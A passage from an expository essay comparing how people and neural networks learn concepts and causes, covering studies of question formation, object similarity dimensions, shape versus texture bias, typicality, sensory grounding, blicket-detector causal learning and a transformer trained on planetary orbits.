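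Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested networks on this problem in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). They trained transformers and an older kind of language network on transcripts of adults talking to children, and the networks became good at predicting the next word in such speech. The researchers then compared the probabilities the networks gave to different ways of forming a question. In another experiment, they trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and then tested them on sentences for which the rules produce different questions.

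In both experiments, the networks' behaviour fitted the word-order rule better than the rule based on sentence structure. The networks learned from much the same kind of words as a child hears and did well on familiar kinds of sentence, but they generalised differently from children. Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning from text alone to form questions as people do would require a stronger bias than these networks had.

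Two later studies, also from 2023, showed that this conclusion depends on how the networks learn. Shikhar Murty and colleagues used small artificial languages, where changes in what a network learns are easier to detect. They reported that ordinary transformers could come to follow sentence structure if training continued long after they had stopped improving on familiar kinds of sentence. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen first trained transformers to fill in missing words and then taught them to form questions. Networks that started with speech to children developed a preference for sentence structure after much less text than those that started with Wikipedia or web pages. Simple speech may therefore be better evidence about structure than the first experiments suggested, at least for some networks and training methods.

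Transcripts also leave out what the speaker meant. A child who hears "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" may see the dog and notice that somebody is about to feed it. In 2024, Yedetore and Najoung Kim trained transformers on sentences paired with formal descriptions of their meanings. These networks followed sentence structure more often than networks trained on the sentences alone, although nobody had built the rule into them.

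## Do today's networks sort things into the categories that people use?

The networks trained on children's input are tiny compared with the language and image models that people use every day. Those larger models have learned from more text and pictures than anyone could take in over a lifetime, so researchers can't match their input to a person's. They can still give people and models the same things to sort, then compare the results.

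Networks sometimes form recognisable categories that nobody taught them. In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio discusses image networks that learned to tell kitchens, airports and forests apart. The labels named only the type of scene, yet single units came to respond to chairs, tables or trees. In networks that generated scenes, researchers could make a door appear in the picture by switching on a unit for doors, though this often failed when they tried to put the door in the sky. López-Rubio concludes that such categories occur naturally in collections of images and don't depend on human knowledge.

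That seems too strong. People took the photographs and chose to sort them by scene. They also judged which units matched a category, so a unit that responded to something without a name would not have counted. López-Rubio acknowledges that networks of other designs learn to recognise scenes without forming units that match a category. A fairer comparison would start from choices that people and networks both make, rather than from a list of categories that people have named.

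### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether people pair two objects can depend on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because the tomato and milk are both food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine.

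The researchers chose 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. A later version of their collection has 4.7 million usable answers from 12,340 people, or less than half a per cent of the possible sets. A program then looks for a small number of dimensions that would explain the answers. It gives every object a number on each dimension, never below zero. The similarity S of two objects is the sum, over all the dimensions, of one object's number multiplied by the other's. For objects i, j and k, the predicted probability that someone leaves out k is

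exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

The program begins with random numbers and adjusts them to make the real answers more probable, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers towards zero. Researchers do not specify the dimensions in advance, but name each one afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values.

Suppose there are two dimensions, "food" and "red". A person's numbers might be (2, 1) for a tomato, (2, 0) for a cucumber and (0, 1) for a fire engine. The similarity is 4 for the tomato and cucumber, 1 for the tomato and fire engine, and 0 for the cucumber and fire engine, so the person leaves out the fire engine with a probability of about 94 per cent. Another learner might have the same dimensions but weigh them differently, with (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the same objects, and would leave out the cucumber with the same probability.

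People often disagree on this task, so always choosing the most popular answer would predict an individual's choice only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A model should therefore be judged against 67 per cent rather than 100. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which studied LLaMA3-70B and other language models, reports that the models' representations still fell short of 67 per cent.

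### What things are and how they look

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take pictures, so it received written definitions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each model's answers, to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people.

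| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that matched a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object needed to explain the choices | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The matches included dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. They were fairly loose, because a match required a correlation of only 0.4, at which one dimension accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the other. People also had dimensions for white, red and black, while neither model had any for particular colours. Gemini had some for shape and texture, such as "round" and "grainy". The models divided things more finely by kind, with separate dimensions for fruit and vegetables, or for livestock and wild animals.

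ChatGPT-3.5 probably had no dimension for red because a definition of a fire engine need not mention its colour. Gemini had none either, even though its input did include colour. A model may represent a colour but give it little weight when asked which object is different. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt emphasising a property such as redness could bring the models' choices closer to people's.

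An earlier study by some of the researchers who compared 162 image networks found the opposite contrast. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, the image network that Dujmović and colleagues had trained to rely on a single pixel. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so Mahner's team calculated its choices from the activity in its last hidden layer, treating the two pictures with the most similar activity as the pair.

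Two raters then judged whether each dimension was about how things look or what they are, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about kind or use, while most of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though the lean was weaker in one of them, CLIP, which had learned to link pictures with captions.

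VGG-16 relied more on appearance than people did, and ChatGPT-3.5 relied more on kind. This is plausible because VGG-16 learned from pixels and ChatGPT-3.5 from text. But the two studies also obtained choices differently, and the method matters. Du and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2-VL, a model that takes pictures and text. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those calculated from its internal activity correlated with people's at 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at only 0.38.

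Dimensions with the same name can also differ in content. The best-matched pairs of dimensions in VGG-16 and people correlated at about 0.80. But VGG-16's animal dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for some pictures of cages and mesh, perhaps because these often surround animals in photographs.

Matching choices can hide differences of this kind, as they did with the colour sorter and the shape sorter in the original orchard. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which most affected each choice. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

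Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that a model's results can correlate with human data even if the model doesn't do what people do. Researchers often seem to reason that if the results correlate, the model must do what people do. If that were true, a model that did something people don't do could not correlate with human data. But networks that match people on ordinary photographs also misclassify slightly altered ones that people recognise easily, and researchers don't conclude from these errors that the original correlation was never there. Guest and Martin argue that a good fit is necessary for a model of the mind but not enough.

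*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size and design of image networks had almost no effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements, while the training pictures and training task had a much larger effect. The networks represented food and animals well, but objects related to sport or royalty badly. This fits the visual bias, because a crown and a throne belong together for reasons other than shape and colour.

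Those image networks are old, and researchers have since given the task to newer models. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on 47 per cent of sets of three materials, where chance was 33 per cent. To judge that score, we need to know how often two people would agree about the same materials. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses prompts that tell models to ignore the background and answer either at once or after step-by-step reasoning. Du and colleagues' instructions left the model free to choose any strategy, so scores from the two studies would not be directly comparable.

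### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known evidence that image networks rely on different features from people comes from pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used a program to give a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, assigned a probability of 63.9 per cent to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

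A network's shape bias is the number of times it names the shape, divided by the number of times it names either the shape or the texture. If it names the shape in 20 of 100 pictures, the texture in 60 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 per cent. ResNet-50 scored about 22 per cent and people about 96 per cent.

The researchers then trained the same design on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer gave any clue to the right label. The network's shape bias rose to about 81 per cent. The original preference for texture had therefore come from the training data, not from a design that made shape impossible to learn.

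Later networks came closer to people's shape bias. Google's ViT-22B, a very large image network from 2023, reached 87 per cent, and the image generator that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested scored even higher. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested a model that takes both pictures and text, and showed that rewording the question could move its shape bias from 49 to 72 per cent. For such models, the score partly measures how they respond to an instruction.

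Critics have also questioned whether the original test measured what it seemed to. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the pictures contained much more texture than shape, since the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat. When the researchers turned the background white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the background returned. Enlarging the object had a similar effect, because doubling a cat's height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area of skin.

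*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures were mixed with other features. In a picture that combined the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair, the "texture" included colours and pieces of outline. The people in the experiment answered by choosing among icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Huber and colleagues' study of children also used icons, so the same doubt applies.

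The 2025 paper instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much recognition declined. It concluded that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as the small contours of an ear or a paw, which would still differ from recognising a cat by its whole outline. ResNet-50 and people did give different answers to the elephant-skinned cat, but the reason is now less certain.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* points out another limit of the test. The test covers only 16 highly familiar categories, whereas psychologists who study children usually test new shapes with new names. A child who learns the word "dax" for a new object would apply it to other objects of the same shape, but a network that names a cat by its shape might not.

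### Good and bad examples

A learner can sort things into the same categories as people and still organise each category differently. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, and an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Psychologists call this typicality, and Eleanor Rosch began measuring it in the 1970s by asking people to rate how well items fitted their categories.

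Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, gathered 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's work and another 1970s study. They tested how closely the groupings in more than 40 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT, matched these categories. For each model, a program sorted the model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

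This broad agreement appeared early in training. In OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then rose only gradually.

Shani and colleagues then checked whether the models placed "robin" closer to "bird" than they placed "penguin". In one version of BERT, this closeness had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category, but in most of the newer models that generate text, the correlation was below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match the typicality ratings worst. Image classifiers with different random seeds showed a related pattern, since they arranged the categories similarly but not the pictures within each category.

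The study also asked how efficiently people and models group things. Any grouping involves a compromise, because a few large groups are easy to specify but contain very different items. Shani and colleagues measure the first cost, complexity, in bits:

complexity = log₂N − (1/N) Σ n log₂n,

where N is the number of items and n is the size of each group. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2, or 1 bit. Eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits. The other cost is spread, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The total score is complexity plus spread, and lower is better.

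The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient distinctions because they are useful for flexible reasoning. But the clustering program is designed to minimize the spread within groups, which is one of the two things the score measures. People didn't form their categories that way, so part of the models' advantage may come from the program rather than the models.

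The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it concerns representations of words, not what a model would say if asked about robins and penguins. The two sets of similarities from Qwen2-VL show that a model's answers can be much closer to people's than its internal distances are. The researchers also couldn't test GPT-5 or Claude, because their makers don't give outsiders access to the models' internal representations.

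### Concepts without senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked models to rate about 4,442 words that large groups of people had already rated. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about how much people experience what the word stands for through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from pictures.

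People don't give identical ratings, so Xu and colleagues first measured how well one person's ratings correlated with another's. They then tested whether a model's ratings correlated less well with a person's than another person's did. For the seven general qualities, the four models showed no sign of doing worse than people in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six were with GPT-4.

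Xu and colleagues suggest that fully human concepts require a good deal of sensory and bodily experience. They support this with the finding that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions closely related to vision. A dimension's closeness to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides having seen pictures. On taste, GPT-3.5 was 2.79 standard deviations from the human baseline, while GPT-4 was only 0.05 away. GPT-4 had never tasted anything, so something else, such as more text or a larger network, must have helped.

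Raja Marjieh, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues (2024) give further reasons for doubt in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT models to compare pairs of sensory stimuli for similarity, and from the answers they recovered the circle of colours and the spiral of musical pitch, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4's training on pictures gave it no clear advantage specific to visual judgements. This study tested whether models know relations such as orange lying between red and yellow, while the other tested whether they know such things as how much people use their hands when they deal with a flower. Text may describe some sensory relations thoroughly and leave out others because everybody takes them for granted.

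The most recent of these comparisons, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), concerns abstract concepts such as justice. It repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that a word brings to mind, this time with 21 language models, some of them among the most advanced available. People's lists for abstract words include sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's in what they drew on. Yet the researchers found features inside Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. A model can evidently represent these things without relying on them as people do when it explains a concept.

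### Which person's category?

Language models let researchers study what can be learned about the senses from words. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, therefore consider these models a powerful way to separate the contributions of language and experience. People blind from birth provide a human comparison, because they speak the same language as sighted people but have no visual experience.

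In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on size, shape and skin texture, but not on colour.

Blind people seemed to work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. For example, they might infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, or infer a bird's shape from the fact that it flies. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words, but they did not. Blind and sighted people therefore shared part of the structure, even though they had reached it in different ways.

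Gemini's lack of colour dimensions counts as a difference from people only because the people who chose the odd ones out could see. If the participants had been blind, Gemini might have differed from them in other ways instead. We also wouldn't say that a blind person lacks the human concept of a flamingo because they can't see its colour.

Sighted speakers of one language also differ from one another. Louis Marti, Steven Piantadosi, Celeste Kidd and a colleague asked people to judge how similar various animals were, and how similar various politicians were. In 2023 they estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty measurably different concepts for even a common noun. The participants were mostly unaware of these differences and overestimated how many others shared their view.

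This can be reconciled with *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), which found that human concepts kept much the same structure whether people listed features, rated pairs or judged which of two things was more like a third. The structures of the language models it tested changed more from task to task. The study combined the answers of many people, which removes individual differences. People can share a broad arrangement, such as placing birds near other birds, while still disagreeing about where to put a penguin.

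Suppose half a group says a penguin is more like a whale than like a finch, and the other half says the opposite. The group's average puts the penguin midway between the two, although no member put it there. A network that also put it midway would match the average perfectly without matching any actual person.

By Freiesleben's more generous standard, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. All of the group's penguin concepts would qualify, and so would any odd category that somebody found a use for. The definition is reasonable, but it makes it very easy for a network to count as having human concepts.

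Xu and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They tested whether a model differs from individual people more than those people differ from one another. Even this baseline can't show that a model has any one person's concepts. For pleasantness, all four models' ratings correlated better with individual people's ratings than those people's ratings did with one another. A model can produce this result by giving the average of people's ratings. If two people rate a word 3 and 7, they are four points apart, but a model's rating of 5 is only two points from each.

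## Do people and networks find the same causes in the same events?

Two learners can sort fruit into the same categories and still disagree about what made it ripen. Hume thought the idea of cause comes from habit, and Kant thought it comes from the mind itself, but on either view a learner has to work out which things cause which. Observation alone often can't settle this, however long it lasts.

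### Different causes, same observations

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Let X be how much rain fell, Y how wet the soil is, and Z how many mushrooms came up. The natural graph is the chain X → Y → Z. Rainfall and the number of mushrooms are correlated, but once we know how wet the soil is, also knowing the rainfall doesn't help us predict the number of mushrooms. Statisticians say that X and Z are independent given Y.

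Someone who had only the numbers could propose the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z, in which mushrooms wet the soil and wet soil brings rain. They could also propose the fork X ← Y → Z, in which wet soil brings both rain and mushrooms. Both ideas are absurd, but they fit just as well. The original chain gives any combination of values the probability

P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y),

where P(y|x) is the probability of y given x. Now P(x)P(y|x) equals P(y)P(x|y), because each is the probability of x and y together. Making that substitution gives P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y), which is the formula for the fork. Replacing P(y)P(z|y) with P(z)P(y|z) then gives the formula for the reverse chain. We reject these graphs because of what we already know about rain, not because of anything in the numbers.

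In the graph X → Y ← Z, the two causes are independent until we know their effect, which is the reverse of what happens with rain and mushrooms. Suppose two switches are each on half the time, independently of each other, and a lamp lights if at least one is on. Before we look at the lamp, knowing whether one switch is on doesn't help us predict the other. If the lamp is lit, the chance that the first switch is on rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then find that the second switch is on, the chance falls back to 1/2, because the second switch is enough to light the lamp. An observer can therefore distinguish this graph from the other three, as long as no hidden variable interferes and the independence isn't a coincidence.

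With only two variables, there is no such pattern. Suppose X and Y both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If X causes Y, then Y could be 0.8X plus random noise with a variance of 0.36, which gives Y a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If Y causes X, the same formula works with the letters swapped. Something unseen could also cause both. All three explanations give the same probability to every pair of values, but they imply different results when someone sets one of the variables.

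| What produces the correlation | Mean of Y after seeing X at 2 | Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | Mean of X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| A hidden cause of both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

If Y causes X, raising X directly doesn't change Y, just as pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't bring rain. Two learners could therefore make identical predictions indefinitely but disagree about whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and so give opposite advice about how to change what happens.

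### How far observation can go

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. At the first level, we ask what to expect of Y when we observe a certain value of X. At the second, we ask what will happen to Y if we force X to that value, cutting it off from its usual causes. At the third, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below because, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains, observing is like an intervention that changes nothing.

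Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. It states that, for almost every causal system, knowing everything one would observe still leaves some questions open about what would happen if one acted. Knowing both still leaves some questions open about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

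As an example of the third level, suppose a farmer tosses a coin to decide which trees to prune, and half the pruned trees bear fruit, as do half the others. Pruning may make no difference to any tree, or it may make half the trees bear fruit and stop the other half from doing so. No experiment of this kind can settle which is true, because the farmer can't both prune a tree and leave it unpruned in the same year.

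The theorem is about data without assumptions, and a learner that makes some can often do better. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and Y is X plus noise that is also −1 or 1 with equal chance. If the learner predicts Y from X, its guess will be 1 too high or 1 too low equally often, whatever X is. If it predicts X from Y, its best guess is half of Y, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, so if the learner assumes that noise is independent of the cause, only X → Y is possible.

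Shohei Shimizu and colleagues extended this idea to larger graphs in 2006. The direction of every arrow can be worked out from observation alone if each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, the arrows form no loops, and no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones. A bell curve hides the direction for much the same reason that it hid the difference between size and brightness in pictures of fruit. A curved relationship between two variables can also reveal which causes the other, if the noise is independent. Timing helps too, but it isn't enough by itself, since cocks crow before sunrise without causing it.

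These assumptions are all inductive biases. A person and a network with different biases could infer opposite causal directions from the same data.

### Learning from experiments that others describe

Acting on the world can replace some of these assumptions, because whoever sets a variable knows what determined its value. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares such an intervention to a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. In Held and Hein's experiment, each step the walking kitten took was a small intervention, while the kitten in the basket could only watch.

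A learner can use an experiment that somebody else carried out, but it needs to know how that person chose what to do. Suppose half the trees in an orchard are sick. Spraying raises the share that bear fruit from 20 to 40 per cent among sick trees and from 80 to 90 per cent among healthy ones. If the farmer sprays only the sick trees, 40 per cent of the sprayed trees and 80 per cent of the others will bear fruit, so the spray will look harmful to a learner that sees only a recording of the spraying and the fruit. If the farmer had tossed a coin for each tree, 65 per cent of the sprayed trees and 50 per cent of the others would have borne fruit.

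Someone who reads that a coin toss decided which trees were sprayed can learn the effect of the spray without running the experiment. A language model can in principle do the same, since its training text includes many accounts of experiments. It may have an advantage over a network that learns only from video, because a written account can include the reason for an action. But the model still has to treat the coin toss as important, and its training text also includes many accounts from people who confused correlation with cause.

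In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's language model LaMDA did badly on causal puzzles from developmental psychology. The researchers suggested that learning about causes might require the learner to explore on its own initiative. LaMDA is long obsolete, and researchers have since tested newer models on one of the same puzzles.

### Which blocks light up the machine?

The puzzle uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the machine lights up for any one blicket (an OR machine) or only for two together (an AND machine).

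*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared what preschool children and university students concluded from the same demonstrations. Some participants saw an AND machine, which stayed dark for each of three objects alone and lit up only for a particular pair. Others saw an OR machine, which lit up for either of two objects alone. All participants then saw the machine with three new objects, D, E and F. It stayed dark three times with D alone and once with E alone, but lit up twice with D and F together and once with all three.

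These last events fit either rule. F is the only blicket if the machine follows the OR rule, but D must be one too if it follows the AND rule. A participant's judgment about D therefore showed which rule they had carried over from the first set of objects. The table comes from the team's second experiment, with 74 children and 82 adults, some of whom saw no training events.

| | Children | Adults |
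|---|---|---|
| Called D a blicket after seeing the AND machine | 92% | 25% |
| Called D a blicket after seeing the OR machine | 32% | 11% |
| Used several objects to light the machine after seeing it work as AND | 21 of 25 | At most 10 of 28 |

As the last row shows, most adults tried to light the machine with a single object. They therefore seem to have had a different belief about what would work, rather than believing in the AND rule and being stricter about what to call a blicket.

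Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group expected beforehand. Suppose a learner thinks the AND demonstrations are 20 times as probable on an AND machine as on an unreliable OR machine. Bayes' rule then raises an initial probability of 25 per cent for AND to 87 per cent, but raises an initial 1 per cent to only 17 per cent. Children who saw no training mostly answered as if one blicket was enough, so the children seemed to prefer OR at first too, but they gave up this preference more easily.

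Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017, *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*) found that people's cognitive flexibility in reasoning about physical machines declined from the preschool years through school age to adolescence and adulthood. A four-year-old and the child's parents may therefore often disagree about how the same machine works, in which case a network could agree with only one side.

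### Language models at the blicket detector

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game for models including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In one version, a model typed commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, then answered questions about the blickets and the rule. In another, it read a description of demonstrations like those Lucas and colleagues had used.

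The models usually recognised OR rules but had trouble with AND rules, across model families, sizes and prompt wordings. When they read the demonstrations, their answers looked more like adults' than children's. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the adult bias from their training text. This is plausible because adults wrote most of that text, but the experiment didn't vary it, so the bias could have another source.

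To reduce this bias, the researchers had a model list many different hypotheses, treated each as equally likely, and asked the model to choose tests that would rule out as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well with AND machines as with OR machines, even with eight objects. It could evidently already represent the unusual AND rule but had been giving it too little weight.

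AND machines are also harder to investigate. If a single object lights the machine, it must be a blicket, but if a pair does, either object might have done it alone or the machine might need both. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, studied this with 306 adults, four objects and a machine that responded to made-up "nexioms". Any of the 16 possible sets of objects could be the nexioms, under either an AND or an OR rule, which made 32 hypotheses.

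A third of the adults chose their own tests. Another third each watched one of these people's tests and saw the results. Although both groups had the same evidence, the watchers identified the right objects on AND machines 45 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for those who had chosen. The remaining adults proposed tests but then saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12 per cent identified the right objects. The researchers conclude that people learn best when they see the results of the tests they chose. One reason may be that people who choose can test the hypothesis they have in mind, while those who watch have to work out why someone else tried a particular pair.

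Adults can reach different causal conclusions from the same events depending on who chose the tests, so a network trained on records of experiments should be compared with people who watched as well as people who acted. Samiei and colleagues report that language models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

The next table shows how often each group that chose its own tests got both the objects and the rule right.

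| | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 succeeded more often than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the "top" people on AND machines, but they defined those people as the ones with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The models' 24 attempts were four runs on each of six arrangements, with settings that allowed little randomness, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate people would. Still, GPT-5's result makes it hard to maintain that language models can't learn unusual causal rules.

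Learners' exploration is harder to interpret. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests on AND machines and 6.4 on OR machines, and the models also tested AND machines more. The four-year-olds in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) performed about 12.4 actions with either machine. Learners may stop earlier with an OR machine because it takes fewer tests to understand, rather than because they are biased.

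### When two causes compete

In the blicket studies, learners have to discover a causal graph. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) instead supplied the graph and tested how people and models reasoned from it. The graph had two causes and a shared effect, like the switches and the lamp. In one story, life in big cities and low interest in religion each made it easier for people to rise in society. Participants learned about one or two of these three things, then rated how likely another was, from 0 to 100.

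The lamp example gives two standards for judging the answers. Learning that one cause is present should not change the probability of the other if we don't know whether the effect occurred. Once we know that it did, finding one cause should make the other less likely. In the example, finding that the second switch is on lowers the probability that the first is on from 67 to 50 per cent. Psychologists call this explaining away.

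The 48 people had taken part in an earlier experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. They departed from both standards, explaining away only weakly and treating one cause as a sign that the other was present. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite of explaining away, and rated one cause as more likely after the other had been found.

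Ratings from Claude and GPT-4o each correlated with people's at about 0.63, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini. The two models that followed the standard most closely were also the most like people overall. Much of the correlation could come from easy questions, such as whether an effect is more likely when both causes are present, so it does not reflect the disagreement about explaining away.

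A larger follow-up, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), tested more than 20 language models on 11 judgements about the same kind of graph. Most models explained away strongly and kept the causes independent, while people again did neither very well. Newer and larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed their answers when the researchers changed the story. On this task, better models have become less like people, although they learned mainly from text that people wrote.

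People's answers may be more sensible than they look. The follow-up study suggests that people allow for causes the story doesn't mention. Suppose a third, hidden switch can also light the lamp and is on half the time. A lit lamp now raises the chance that the first switch is on to only 4/7, or 57 per cent. Finding the second switch on lowers that chance to 50 per cent, a drop of 7 points instead of the 17 without a hidden switch. Explaining away should therefore be weak in everyday life, where many causes are hidden. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) notes that the prompts never told the models whether to consider unmentioned causes, so it is unclear which answer is correct.

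### Orbits without gravity

A story about cities comes with its causes in words. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could get from raw observations to the law behind them. Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also accounts for much else:

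F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance always cuts the force to a quarter.

The team trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in systems it had not been trained on. To find out what else it had learned, the team used a test they call an inductive bias probe. This is like telling the two shape sorters in the orchard that a tall fruit is an apple, then seeing how each revises its other answers.

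The probe has these steps:

1. Choose a candidate account of the world. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies at a given moment determine everything that follows. Together they make up the system's state.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and give the network a few examples of it to learn from.
3. See what the network predicts for other cases, then repeat this with many invented quantities.
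4. Check whether cases with similar states get similar predictions, and cases with different states get different ones.

A network that organised orbits as Newton did should pass the test, because it would naturally generalise from the state. The transformer did badly across 100 of these small datasets. It often treated orbits with similar states differently, and often failed to distinguish orbits whose states differed.

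Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force, and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, so it did not include distance. When the team gave a simple learner the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

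This comparison has a weakness, because the simple learner received the masses directly and the network did not. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also takes a stronger pull to move, so a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around the sun. A network that sees only the path can't work out the mass, which the force depends on. Three of the team's checks suggest that the missing masses don't explain the whole failure. In one test, they scaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass dropped out, and the predictions were still poor. In the test that produced the five formulas, they showed the network two true forces from each new system, which should have made up for the missing mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal how heavy each one is. That network's formula made the force shrink exponentially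 with distance, which is also wrong.

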